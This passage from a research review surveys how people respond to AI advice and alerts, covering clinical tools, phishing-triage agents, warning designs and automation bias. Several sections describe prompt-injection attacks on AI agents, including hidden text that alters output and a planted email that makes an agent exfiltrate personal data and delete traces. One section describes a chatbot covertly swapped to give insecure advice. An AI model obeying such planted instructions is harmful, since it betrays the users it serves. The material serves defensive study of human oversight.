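Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. People who see several false alerts become warier, so ideally each participant would see only one alert, among ordinary messages. Researchers would need about 390 people in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who act, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four versions of a genuine alert and four of a fake one would take about 3,100 participants.

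Even then, the experiment would measure only how users respond to alerts that reach them. Researchers would also need to run a large set of genuine and fake emails through real assistants and count how many each one relays, rewords or leaves out. Multiplying the share of fake emails that an assistant relays by the share of users who act on them gives the overall risk from a fake email. Researchers could then compare this with the risk in an ordinary inbox after spam filtering.

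## How do people respond to alerts from current AI assistants?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the closest evidence comes from trials in which language models warned or advised people at work. Most participants were clinicians or security analysts, who know their fields far better than the average Gmail user knows bank fraud. The assistants also mostly generated their own alerts rather than relaying messages from a bank. But the advice was the kind that language models now give, and the largest trial involved real patients.

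### Automatic alerts in Kenyan clinics

Many patients in Kenya see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, instead of a doctor. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language-model tool at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

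The tool, AI Consult, is part of the clinics' electronic record system. While the officer fills in the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers don't have to ask for this advice, and they can copy it into the record, change it or ignore it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped a clinician who then referred a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

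It is unclear whether the tool made patients healthier. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and harms such as a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction in failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Independent reviewers did not link any of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool.

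The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so their notes may have improved more than the care they gave.

### What the officers did with red alerts

A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

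The officers were much more responsive than doctors, who override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. This could be because the red alerts were more accurate, since nearly all of them came with sound advice, while most drug alerts need no action. But the officers also had less training than most of those doctors and fewer colleagues to consult, which could explain the difference too.

The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. That figure probably overstates how badly the officers did, because the panel was strict about partial responses. It approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow part of it. For example, an officer who got a red alert with several suggestions might have ordered the recommended test but kept the original prescription. If every partial response had counted as reasonable, the unjustified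 share would have been about 23%. Some officers may also have had good reasons that the medical records don't show, such as a patient who refused a test or couldn't pay for one.

A flow chart by Agweyu and colleagues shows what happened when the advice was bad. With some of its categories combined, the counts are:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
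|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or somewhat unsafe (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice. But they rejected unsafe advice more often, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. If we count partial responses as following, they followed 78% of safe advice and 60% of unsafe advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. That is roughly half the value for the medical students who received right and wrong drug alerts.

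This estimate is rough because there were only 42 pieces of unsafe advice, and the true rate of following such advice could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Officers who partly followed unsafe advice may also have left out the dangerous part, which would make them better judges of the advice than the d′ suggests.

The officers' most common mistake was ignoring good advice. They completely ignored safe advice 206 times and followed unsafe advice, at least in part, 25 times. If they had followed every red alert, they would have followed another 17 pieces of unsafe advice but ignored none of the safe advice. That would have been better unless following unsafe advice was on average more than about 12 times as harmful as ignoring safe advice. People in the experiments by Berger and colleagues also gave the AI too little weight.

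The panel's safety review covered red alerts but not green signals, so the trial doesn't show how often officers missed a problem because the tool had shown green.

### The earlier version of the tool

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked for its advice. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt these recommendations fully in 25 consultations and partly in 42, and they did not act on them in the other 48.

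Clinicians thus followed 22% of the harmful advice fully and 58% at least partly. In the later trial, the figures for unsafe red alerts were 21% and 60%. The close match is partly luck, given the small numbers, but it suggests the later result was not a fluke. It is also a little surprising, because one might expect people who ask for advice to take more of it than people who get it unasked.

The tool's good advice seems to have had less influence. Reviewers saw some risk to the patient in the clinicians' original notes in 666 cases. The tool's advice led clinicians to reduce that risk in only 118 of them (18%). Agweyu and colleagues call this asymmetric adoption of harmful and beneficial advice. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since harmful advice that matched what a clinician already intended to do could still count as adopted. Reviewers found no harm to patients from any of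 the harmful recommendations.

Clinicians had asked for the tool's advice, but in 62% of the consultations they made no changes in response to it. They weren't necessarily responding too little, because the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes.

### Security analysts and wrong verdicts

The best evidence on whether false alarms or false reassurance does more damage comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Companies often ask employees to report suspicious emails, and security analysts then work out which ones are phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into giving up a password or money. In the study, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft sorted such emails, some of them with help from an AI agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

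The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and adding plausible explanations. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five shown with the verdict "malicious" and 20 with the verdict "safe". One verdict in each group was wrong.

Fifty-six analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. They knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "safe" ones were correct. Another 52 analysts had no agent. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but without its verdicts. All analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and spotting a malicious email was worth four times as many points as clearing a safe one.

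The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. Analysts without the agent never saw its verdicts, so their figures show how often analysts would have reached the same verdict anyway.

| | With the agent's verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Called a malicious email malicious, as the agent did | 88% | 82% |
| Called a safe email malicious, as the agent wrongly did | 54% | 48% |
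| Called a safe email safe, as the agent did | 86% | 65% |
| Called a malicious email safe, as the agent wrongly did | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "malicious" verdict made analysts only 6 percentage points more likely to make the same mistake, an increase that could easily be due to chance, but a wrong "safe" verdict made them 29 points more likely to let an attack through.

Bono doesn't report d′, but we calculated it from these percentages. For emails the agent called malicious, d′ is about 1.07 with the agent and 0.97 without. For emails it called safe, the corresponding values are about 1.18 and 1.34. So seeing the verdicts barely changed how well analysts could tell the agent's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

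The "safe" verdicts did lower the analysts' response threshold, c, which fell from 0.28 to −0.49 by the same calculation. Analysts therefore needed much less evidence to accept an email as safe, whether or not it was. For "malicious" verdicts, c fell only from −0.43 to −0.64.

The contrast between the two kinds of mistake is less certain than it looks because each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a wrong "malicious" verdict runs from 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. For a wrong "safe" verdict, it runs from 12 to 46 points more. These ranges overlap, so false alarms may have misled analysts too.

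The agent was useful even with its planted mistakes. On average, analysts who saw its verdicts judged about 21 of the 25 emails correctly, compared with 17 for those who did not see them. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails, so the whole gain came from dismissing harmless ones.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges safe, so no analyst reviews them. Bono argues that this makes little difference, because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. However, analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time, and they would catch none of the attacks they never saw. At the error rates in the experiment, analysts would find 81% of malicious emails if they reviewed everything and 70% if they reviewed only the ones judged suspicious. Reviewing everything would mean looking at five times as many emails, which would be a poor use of time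 if the agent hardly ever misses an attack, as with the original 93 emails.

Microsoft has an interest in the result. A vendor would be glad to report that analysts don't accept its agent's warnings without checking them. The less flattering finding, that they often accept its reassurances, also supports the way the product works. Independent researchers should repeat the experiment, ideally giving each analyst several wrong warnings and several wrong reassurances.

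### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

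Physicians given unaltered recommendations chose the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given some faulty ones. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases with faulty recommendations, physicians were right in about 62% of those cases, a drop of 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the rest, accuracy fell by about 41 points among those who did consult it.

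Both groups in this trial had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without that advice. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but the researchers would have needed a third group without access to find out whether wrong advice is worse than none.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with a percentage presented as an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate either matched or contradicted the report's findings, so residents could detect a wrong one by reading the report carefully.

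Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, recommended the right next step about 90% of the time whether the estimate was correct or not. Early-stage residents did so 77% of the time when the estimate was correct and 45% when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was falsely low for a cancer, and from 76% to 48% when it was falsely high for a harmless finding.

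False reassurance again did more damage than false alarms, but each of these percentages comes from only 25 answers, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of case. The effect of experience is much clearer. Advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5. Early-stage residents typically rated theirs at 3, so they had some doubts but often followed the estimates anyway.

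*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar mismatch. When a model gave physicians a biased answer about a patient with a rare blood disease, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate the model's answer as neutral or poor. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help.

### Good advice that doctors didn't use

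Other trials found that doctors made too little use of a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a model along with their usual reference sources to doctors who had only the usual sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors who took part, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

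If the doctors had copied the model's answers, they would have scored much better. Some may have distrusted it, and others may not have known what to ask. People don't need to know what to ask an assistant that sends alerts unprompted, but they may still distrust it.

Doctors were more willing to change their minds when a researcher presented the advice to them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The doctors answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

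On average, these revisions removed about two-fifths of the original mistakes. Since every doctor received the advice, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. Only 12% were initially right about how urgently to treat the patient, so most had a lot to gain from following the advice.

### A trial that found no copying

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI in ordinary practice. A chatbot at two hospitals in western China interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, and about a third of the patients did not use the chatbot.

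The researchers then used a classifier to try to identify, from the specialists' notes, which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

This is good evidence that the reports did not change specialists' decisions much overall, but weaker evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. The reports agreed with about two-thirds of the specialists' diagnoses and openly disagreed with very few, while most of the remaining notes were blank. When the AI and the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, copying can't be detected. The researchers planted no errors, and a handful of wrong diagnoses that doctors had copied would be hard to find among 2,069 sets of notes.

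The specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report. They were about to examine the patient, so perhaps they skimmed it for the patient's history and then formed their own view. But they apparently made some use of the reports, because consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot.

### Following a chatbot without trusting it

An attacker who takes control of an assistant can make it give bad advice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who didn't work in security to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

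Each of the 15 people faced two tasks with bad advice. Eight followed the advice both times, four followed it once and three never did, so people followed it in 20 of 30 cases, or two-thirds.

Many participants had doubts. Of the 28 trust ratings that Lit and colleagues report for the bad chatbot, 17 indicated distrust. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience with firewalls. Another opened two risky network ports and later said they would not trust a chatbot to help the average person set up a computer securely. A survey asking these people whether they trusted the assistant would have badly underestimated how often they followed its advice.

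People were better at rejecting bad advice on familiar subjects. Most of those who received the advice about screen locks recognised it as wrong, but several thought running two antivirus programs at once sounded sensible.

People would probably follow such advice less often at home than they did in the experiment. Participants had no internet access, so they could check the chatbot only against what they already knew. The laptop was simulated, and participants were instructed to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice. By the definition used so far, some of this deference was not harmful, because no feasible check would have exposed the mistake. The next section covers a larger experiment on compromised agents, with 303 participants.

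### The general public

The evidence on the public is less detailed. Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI advice makes people less accurate, but their experiments used puzzles, which people can work out for themselves.

Medical advice is harder for people to check. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports that participants in MIT research showed a strong tendency to seek unnecessary care or unsafe treatment in response to wrong AI answers. People may be more willing to say they would seek treatment than to seek it, so this is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. It is unclear whether the public neglects good medical advice from an AI as often as the Kenyan officers did.

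Columbia University DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own view. Both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making a judgement, especially doctors who saw a language model's explanation first.

This supports the earlier suggestion that doctors resist drug alerts partly because they have already made up their minds. An inbox summary always comes before the user has read the emails, since its purpose is to save the user from reading them.

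### Did the older experiments predict this?

In the cockpit and drug-alert experiments, students followed about 65% of wrong alerts. The newer figures are similar or slightly lower, so by this measure language models have not made people far more gullible. The Kenyan officers at least partly followed 60% of unsafe advice, the analysts agreed with 54% of wrong "malicious" verdicts and 46% of wrong "safe" ones, and the people with the manipulated chatbot followed bad advice in two-thirds of tasks.

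These rates include mistakes that people would have made without any advice. The next table shows how much people's error rate rose, in percentage points, because the AI or automated aid was wrong.

| | False alarm | False reassurance or missing alert |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the cockpit aid | about 65 | 38 |
| Medical students with drug alerts | 57 | 29 |
| Security analysts with the AI agent | 6 | 29 |
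| Early-stage radiology residents with risk estimates | 28 | 44 |

The comparison is loose. The residents' figures use a correct estimate as the baseline, rather than no estimate, so they probably overstate the damage. Also, the students received no alert when their aids missed a problem, whereas the analysts and residents saw an explicit statement that the risk was low.

False reassurance had a fairly consistent effect, between 29 and 44 points, while the effect of false alarms varied from 6 to 65. False reassurance misled the analysts and the early-stage residents more than false alarms did, but false alarms misled both groups of students more.

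The variation may depend on what people do after an alert. Students completed the cockpit task by pressing the button the aid indicated. A "safe" verdict gives people no reason to look again, but a "malicious" verdict directed analysts to an email, and examining emails was their job. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts who didn't, so they had a better chance of noticing a false alarm, much like the readers of marked mammograms.

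An inbox alert could lead to either response. "Your bank has reported a new sign-in" could prompt the user to check, much as the verdict prompted the analysts. "You must act now", with a link, is more like the cockpit aid.

People who had already formed a view were the most likely to under-respond. The Kenyan officers had typed in their own plans before the red alert appeared, and the American doctors who gained little from a language model had a case to work through and familiar reference sources. People who knew little about the subject, such as the early-stage residents and the participants who had never set up a firewall, were the most likely to over-respond. Someone reading an alert about their bank account usually has neither a prior view nor much expertise, so they are more likely to over-respond, as long as acting is easy.

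For ordinary errors, false reassurance may do little damage overall. The assistant in the bank example misses 5 of every 100 break-ins. If its silence made users 29 percentage points less likely to notice those five themselves, they would overlook one or two more, a small loss compared with the 95 the assistant flags.

An attacker can change these numbers. If an assistant follows instructions like those in the emails Barracuda found, it can miss every email the attacker sends. In Microsoft's trial, a wrong "safe" verdict raised the share of professional analysts who accepted a malicious email from about one in six to nearly half.

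## Which interface changes reduce harmful deference?

An interface change is worth making if it leads people to follow fewer wrong alerts while they keep following the right ones. It should improve their ability to distinguish right alerts from wrong ones (d′), not just make them warier of all alerts. Few experiments measure both outcomes, and the one closest to the problem of a hijacked assistant measures neither directly.

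### Three warnings about a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people online to do everyday and office tasks with an AI agent, without telling them that the study was about security. Each person did three of nine tasks, and every task included an attack that turned the agent against its user. Invisible text in a job advert made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. Hidden instructions in a patient's questionnaire made it report a dangerously high depression score. In the email task, a planted message got the agent to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence.

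Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder accompanied every answer from the agent. An interrupting alert stopped the task when the agent produced something suspicious, until the participant acknowledged the alert.

Participants then said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's work. They had in 8.6% of cases with the static notice, 20% with the reminder, and 25% with the interrupting alert. Fewer could describe the attack correctly, with 2.7% doing so after the static notice and 17.2% after the interrupting alert. Only 24% had noticed the static notice itself.

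The benefit of interrupting people varied a lot between tasks. Compared with the static notice, the interrupting alert raised the share who noticed something from 6% to 40% for the cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for a travel booking and from 9% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone who rereads a cover letter can spot an odd spelling, but checking a fare or an agent's handling of an inbox takes much longer. This is plausible, but judging by the percentages, probably only about 20 people per task saw the interrupting alert, so 15% would be three people. The email attack also deleted its own traces, which would make it hard to detect even with careful checking.

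Some participants trusted the agent more because it displayed warnings. Those who had noticed nothing wrong often reported increased trust, especially if they had seen the reminder or the interrupting alert. One participant, who took the alert as a sign of a well-made product, wrote that it "improved my overall sense of safety".

The study is good evidence that people miss this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence about which warning to use. People can notice something odd and still act on it, and Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing. Someone who has just dismissed a security alert has an obvious reason to answer "unsure", even if they saw nothing wrong. Every group got a warning, so we can't tell whether the static notice had any effect. And because every task contained an attack, the study can't show whether the warnings would also have made people reject good work.

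The group sizes are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues report assigning people at random to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their main results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the assignment was not random, the groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants who were confident that they could spot problems with AI noticed an attack about as often as those who weren't. Those who put little trust in the agent's work noticed more often than those who trusted it (23% against 7%), but everyone rated their trust after the task, so noticing the attack may have lowered it.

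### Stopping people before they click

Research on browser phishing warnings provides clearer evidence because it records what people do. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, supposedly for a study of online shopping. The researchers then sent them phishing emails about the orders, with links to fake login pages.

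Nine of the ten people who saw no warning entered their details on a fake page, as did nine of the ten who saw a passive warning, a small box that offered no choices. The box could take five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it, so six of the ten missed it at least once. Internet Explorer's active warning filled the screen and made people choose whether to continue, but nine of the 20 people who saw it still entered their details. None of the 20 people who saw Firefox's active warning did.

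The two active warnings probably differed in effect because Internet Explorer's looked like a less serious warning that people often saw. Half of Internet Explorer users recognised their warning, compared with a fifth of Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. Habituation to one kind of warning had carried over to another.

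Participants used whichever browser they already had, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. The warnings were also always correct, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people can tell correct warnings from false ones. But *Alice in Warningland* found that people outside the laboratory also heeded most of the phishing warnings it recorded.

The active warnings did not correct what people believed about the emails. About a third of those who obeyed a warning and left the fake site still thought the email was genuine and their order would now be cancelled. Similarly, a user who still believes a planted bank alert might avoid its link but call the phone number below it. Some Firefox users responded better. Ten rechecked the web address or the email's sender details, and another decided to leave the page and log in from the shop's own front page.

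The newest large experiment, reported in *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025), included genuine links as well as phishing ones. Participants played an office worker handling an inbox of 14 emails, three of which were phishing. After clicking a link, some had to pick out, highlight or retype the domain name, the part of a web address that identifies whose site it is. If their answer didn't match the link's real destination, the page displayed both and asked whether to continue.

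Another group saw an ordinary warning page that showed the address. A third group had to drag the pieces of the address into place, which took effort but could not be done wrong. The table shows the results for the 1,573 American participants. We calculated d′ and c from the rates. For the last two columns, we applied the costs from the earlier bank example to 100 alerts, assuming that people follow right alerts as often as genuine links and wrong alerts as often as phishing links.

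| | Visited genuine links | Visited phishing links | d′ | c | Hours lost, no attacker | Hours lost, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 90.6% | 74.5% | 0.66 | −0.99 | 93 | 274 |
| Warning page | 87.9% | 57.2% | 0.99 | −0.68 | 87 | 226 |
| Dragging task | 89.4% | 61.0% | 0.97 | −0.76 | 85 | 234 |
| Inspection tasks | 82.1% | 35.0% | 1.30 | −0.27 | 87 | 170 |

The inspection tasks doubled d′, which means people became better at telling genuine links from fake ones, not just more suspicious. The tasks also raised the response threshold, and people visited fewer genuine links. Lain and colleagues report that this drop was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter if it is real. With no attacker, the tasks save barely more time on wrong alerts than people lose by ignoring more correct ones. With five planted alerts in every hundred, the tasks would save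 about 100 hours.

Dragging the address into place worked no better than a plain warning page, so extra effort alone was not enough. The inspection tasks seem to have helped because they compared where people thought they were going with where the link led. For example, when an address was misspelled, such as "paypai" for "paypal", people who had to retype the name usually typed the correct spelling, and the mismatch exposed the fake. Of them, 17% ended up on the fake site, compared with 79% of people with no help.

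The tasks typically took six to ten seconds. They can't help someone who doesn't know their bank's real web address, and many people found the idea of a domain name confusing. Between a third and a half of those given a genuine link got the highlighting or typing task wrong, although most of them continued anyway. Lain and colleagues recommend using such tasks only occasionally, since people might start doing them without thinking if every link required one.

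### Grading alerts by severity and likelihood

If interruptions work only when they are rare, an assistant has to choose which alerts should interrupt the user. Hospitals have faced the same problem with drug alerts. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American academic hospitals whose systems used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital interrupted doctors in the same way for every interaction, while the other sorted alerts into three tiers by severity. For the most dangerous combinations, doctors had to cancel one of the drugs. They had to respond to moderately severe alerts, and the mildest alerts appeared without interrupting them.

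Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts because they could not override them, while doctors at the other hospital accepted 34%. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative. These alerts interrupted doctors at both hospitals, but doctors accepted 29% of them at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. Separating out the trivial alerts may have made doctors take the rest more seriously. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not check whether the accepted alerts were right.

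Alerts can also indicate how likely a problem is. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared ordinary alarms with graded ones, which distinguished likely from less likely problems, while participants also worked on another task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more and did better on both tasks. When people could check alarms against other information, those with ordinary alarms did worse on the other task, but those with graded alarms, who could save their checks for the doubtful cases, did not.

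Showing a few levels of confidence may work as well as showing an exact probability. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people judged 68.9% of statements correctly without any AI estimate, and 72.3% when they saw the AI's exact estimate of the chance that each statement was true. They did just as well (72.5%) when they saw only one of three values, 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on which range the estimate fell in. Agarwal and colleagues compare the three-value version to a stoplight, but participants saw percentages, so the experiment did not test whether red, yellow and green would work as well.

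It would be safer to grade the severity of relayed alerts by the action the user would take in response than by the wording of the original message, because an attacker can make any email sound like an emergency. A request to move savings or change a supplier's bank details should interrupt the user even if it reads like routine paperwork, while an alert that only leads the user to open the bank's app can appear in the ordinary list.

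### Expressing doubt and giving reasons

An assistant can express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from what appeared to be an AI search engine. When those answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, so they must have gained more from rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

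Having the assistant express doubt helps only if it does so in the right cases. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still hard to calculate reliably how uncertain a language model is. With relayed alerts, there is uncertainty about both what the message says and whether it is genuine. An assistant may have strong evidence that an email reports a break-in to the user's bank account, but no evidence that the bank sent it. If the assistant then says "I'm 95% confident" because its summary is probably accurate, it would mislead the user about whether the break-in happened.

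The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together.

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In a hard maze, an explanation that was easy to check against the maze reduced over-reliance, because checking it took much less work than solving the maze. In an easy maze, which people could solve on their own, the explanation made little difference.

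Explanations that people can't easily check may simply make an answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

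Users can check an assistant's explanation of a bank alert more easily if it includes specific details. They have no way to check a claim that the activity "matches a known pattern of account takeover". But if the assistant reports a sign-in from a phone in Leeds at 07:12, a user who was setting up a new phone there at that time would know the sign-in was their own. An attacker can also invent a time and place, so a detail the user doesn't recognise doesn't prove that someone else accessed the account.

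### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

People who have already formed an opinion are harder to mislead, so some designers make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two related ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants least liked the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

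A smaller experiment suggests that the benefit may come partly from a general reluctance to agree with the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended their first answer. This looks more like a higher threshold for agreeing with the AI than a better ability to tell when it was right, much like the effect of the three interventions that Bo and colleagues tested.

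This design would mostly defeat the purpose of an inbox summary, which is to spare the user from reading the emails. It could still work for the few messages that ask for money. The assistant would show the original email and ask whether the user was expecting it before giving its own assessment. Nobody seems to have tested this with relayed alerts.

### Notices that AI can make mistakes

The easiest change is a general notice that the AI may be wrong. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute had people classify invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind, with a 60–40 split. People could check each suggestion by looking carefully at the sample on the screen.

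In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples where the AI was wrong. The error rate was 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who received no figure. The first two descriptions are equivalent, and the difference in error rates between those groups could be due to chance. All three groups did about equally well on the samples where the AI was right.

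The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the warning reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. Errors stayed at about 6% on equally hard samples that came with correct advice, so the warning did not make people less accurate when the advice was right. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the same warning reduced errors on the misleading samples only from 35% to 32%, not a significant difference. People who did the task without any AI made errors on 4% of these samples.

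The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had not received the warning kept making the AI's characteristic mistake more often than people who had worked alone. People who had received the warning did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone.

So a notice sometimes helps and takes almost no effort to add, but depending on one would be unwise. These participants also read it on a separate screen just before a 14-minute task. Users would soon stop noticing a line of grey text under every inbox summary.

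The weakness of such notices matters for European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to stay aware of their own possible automation bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a notice, and Vicente and Matute point out that the law does not define adequate supervision. The article covers high-risk uses, such as many medical devices and hiring tools, so it would usually not apply to an ordinary inbox assistant. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

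### Showing the verdict only in some cases

Designers can change when people see an assistant's verdict, instead of how it is presented. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with their fact-checkers. In one version, the AI alone decided the cases where it was confident, which were statements it gave a below 33% or above 69% chance of being true. People judged the rest with the AI's estimate in front of them. This combination was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw its estimate for every statement.

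In another version, people judged the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's estimate, and the combination did just as well (74.7%). The estimate therefore added almost nothing to people's own judgment in those cases. However, people who saw no estimates for any statement did worse (68.9%).

This suggests that an assistant could handle obvious newsletters itself and pass on doubtful messages in their original form, without a verdict that could bias the reader. As models improve, it would pass on fewer messages. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

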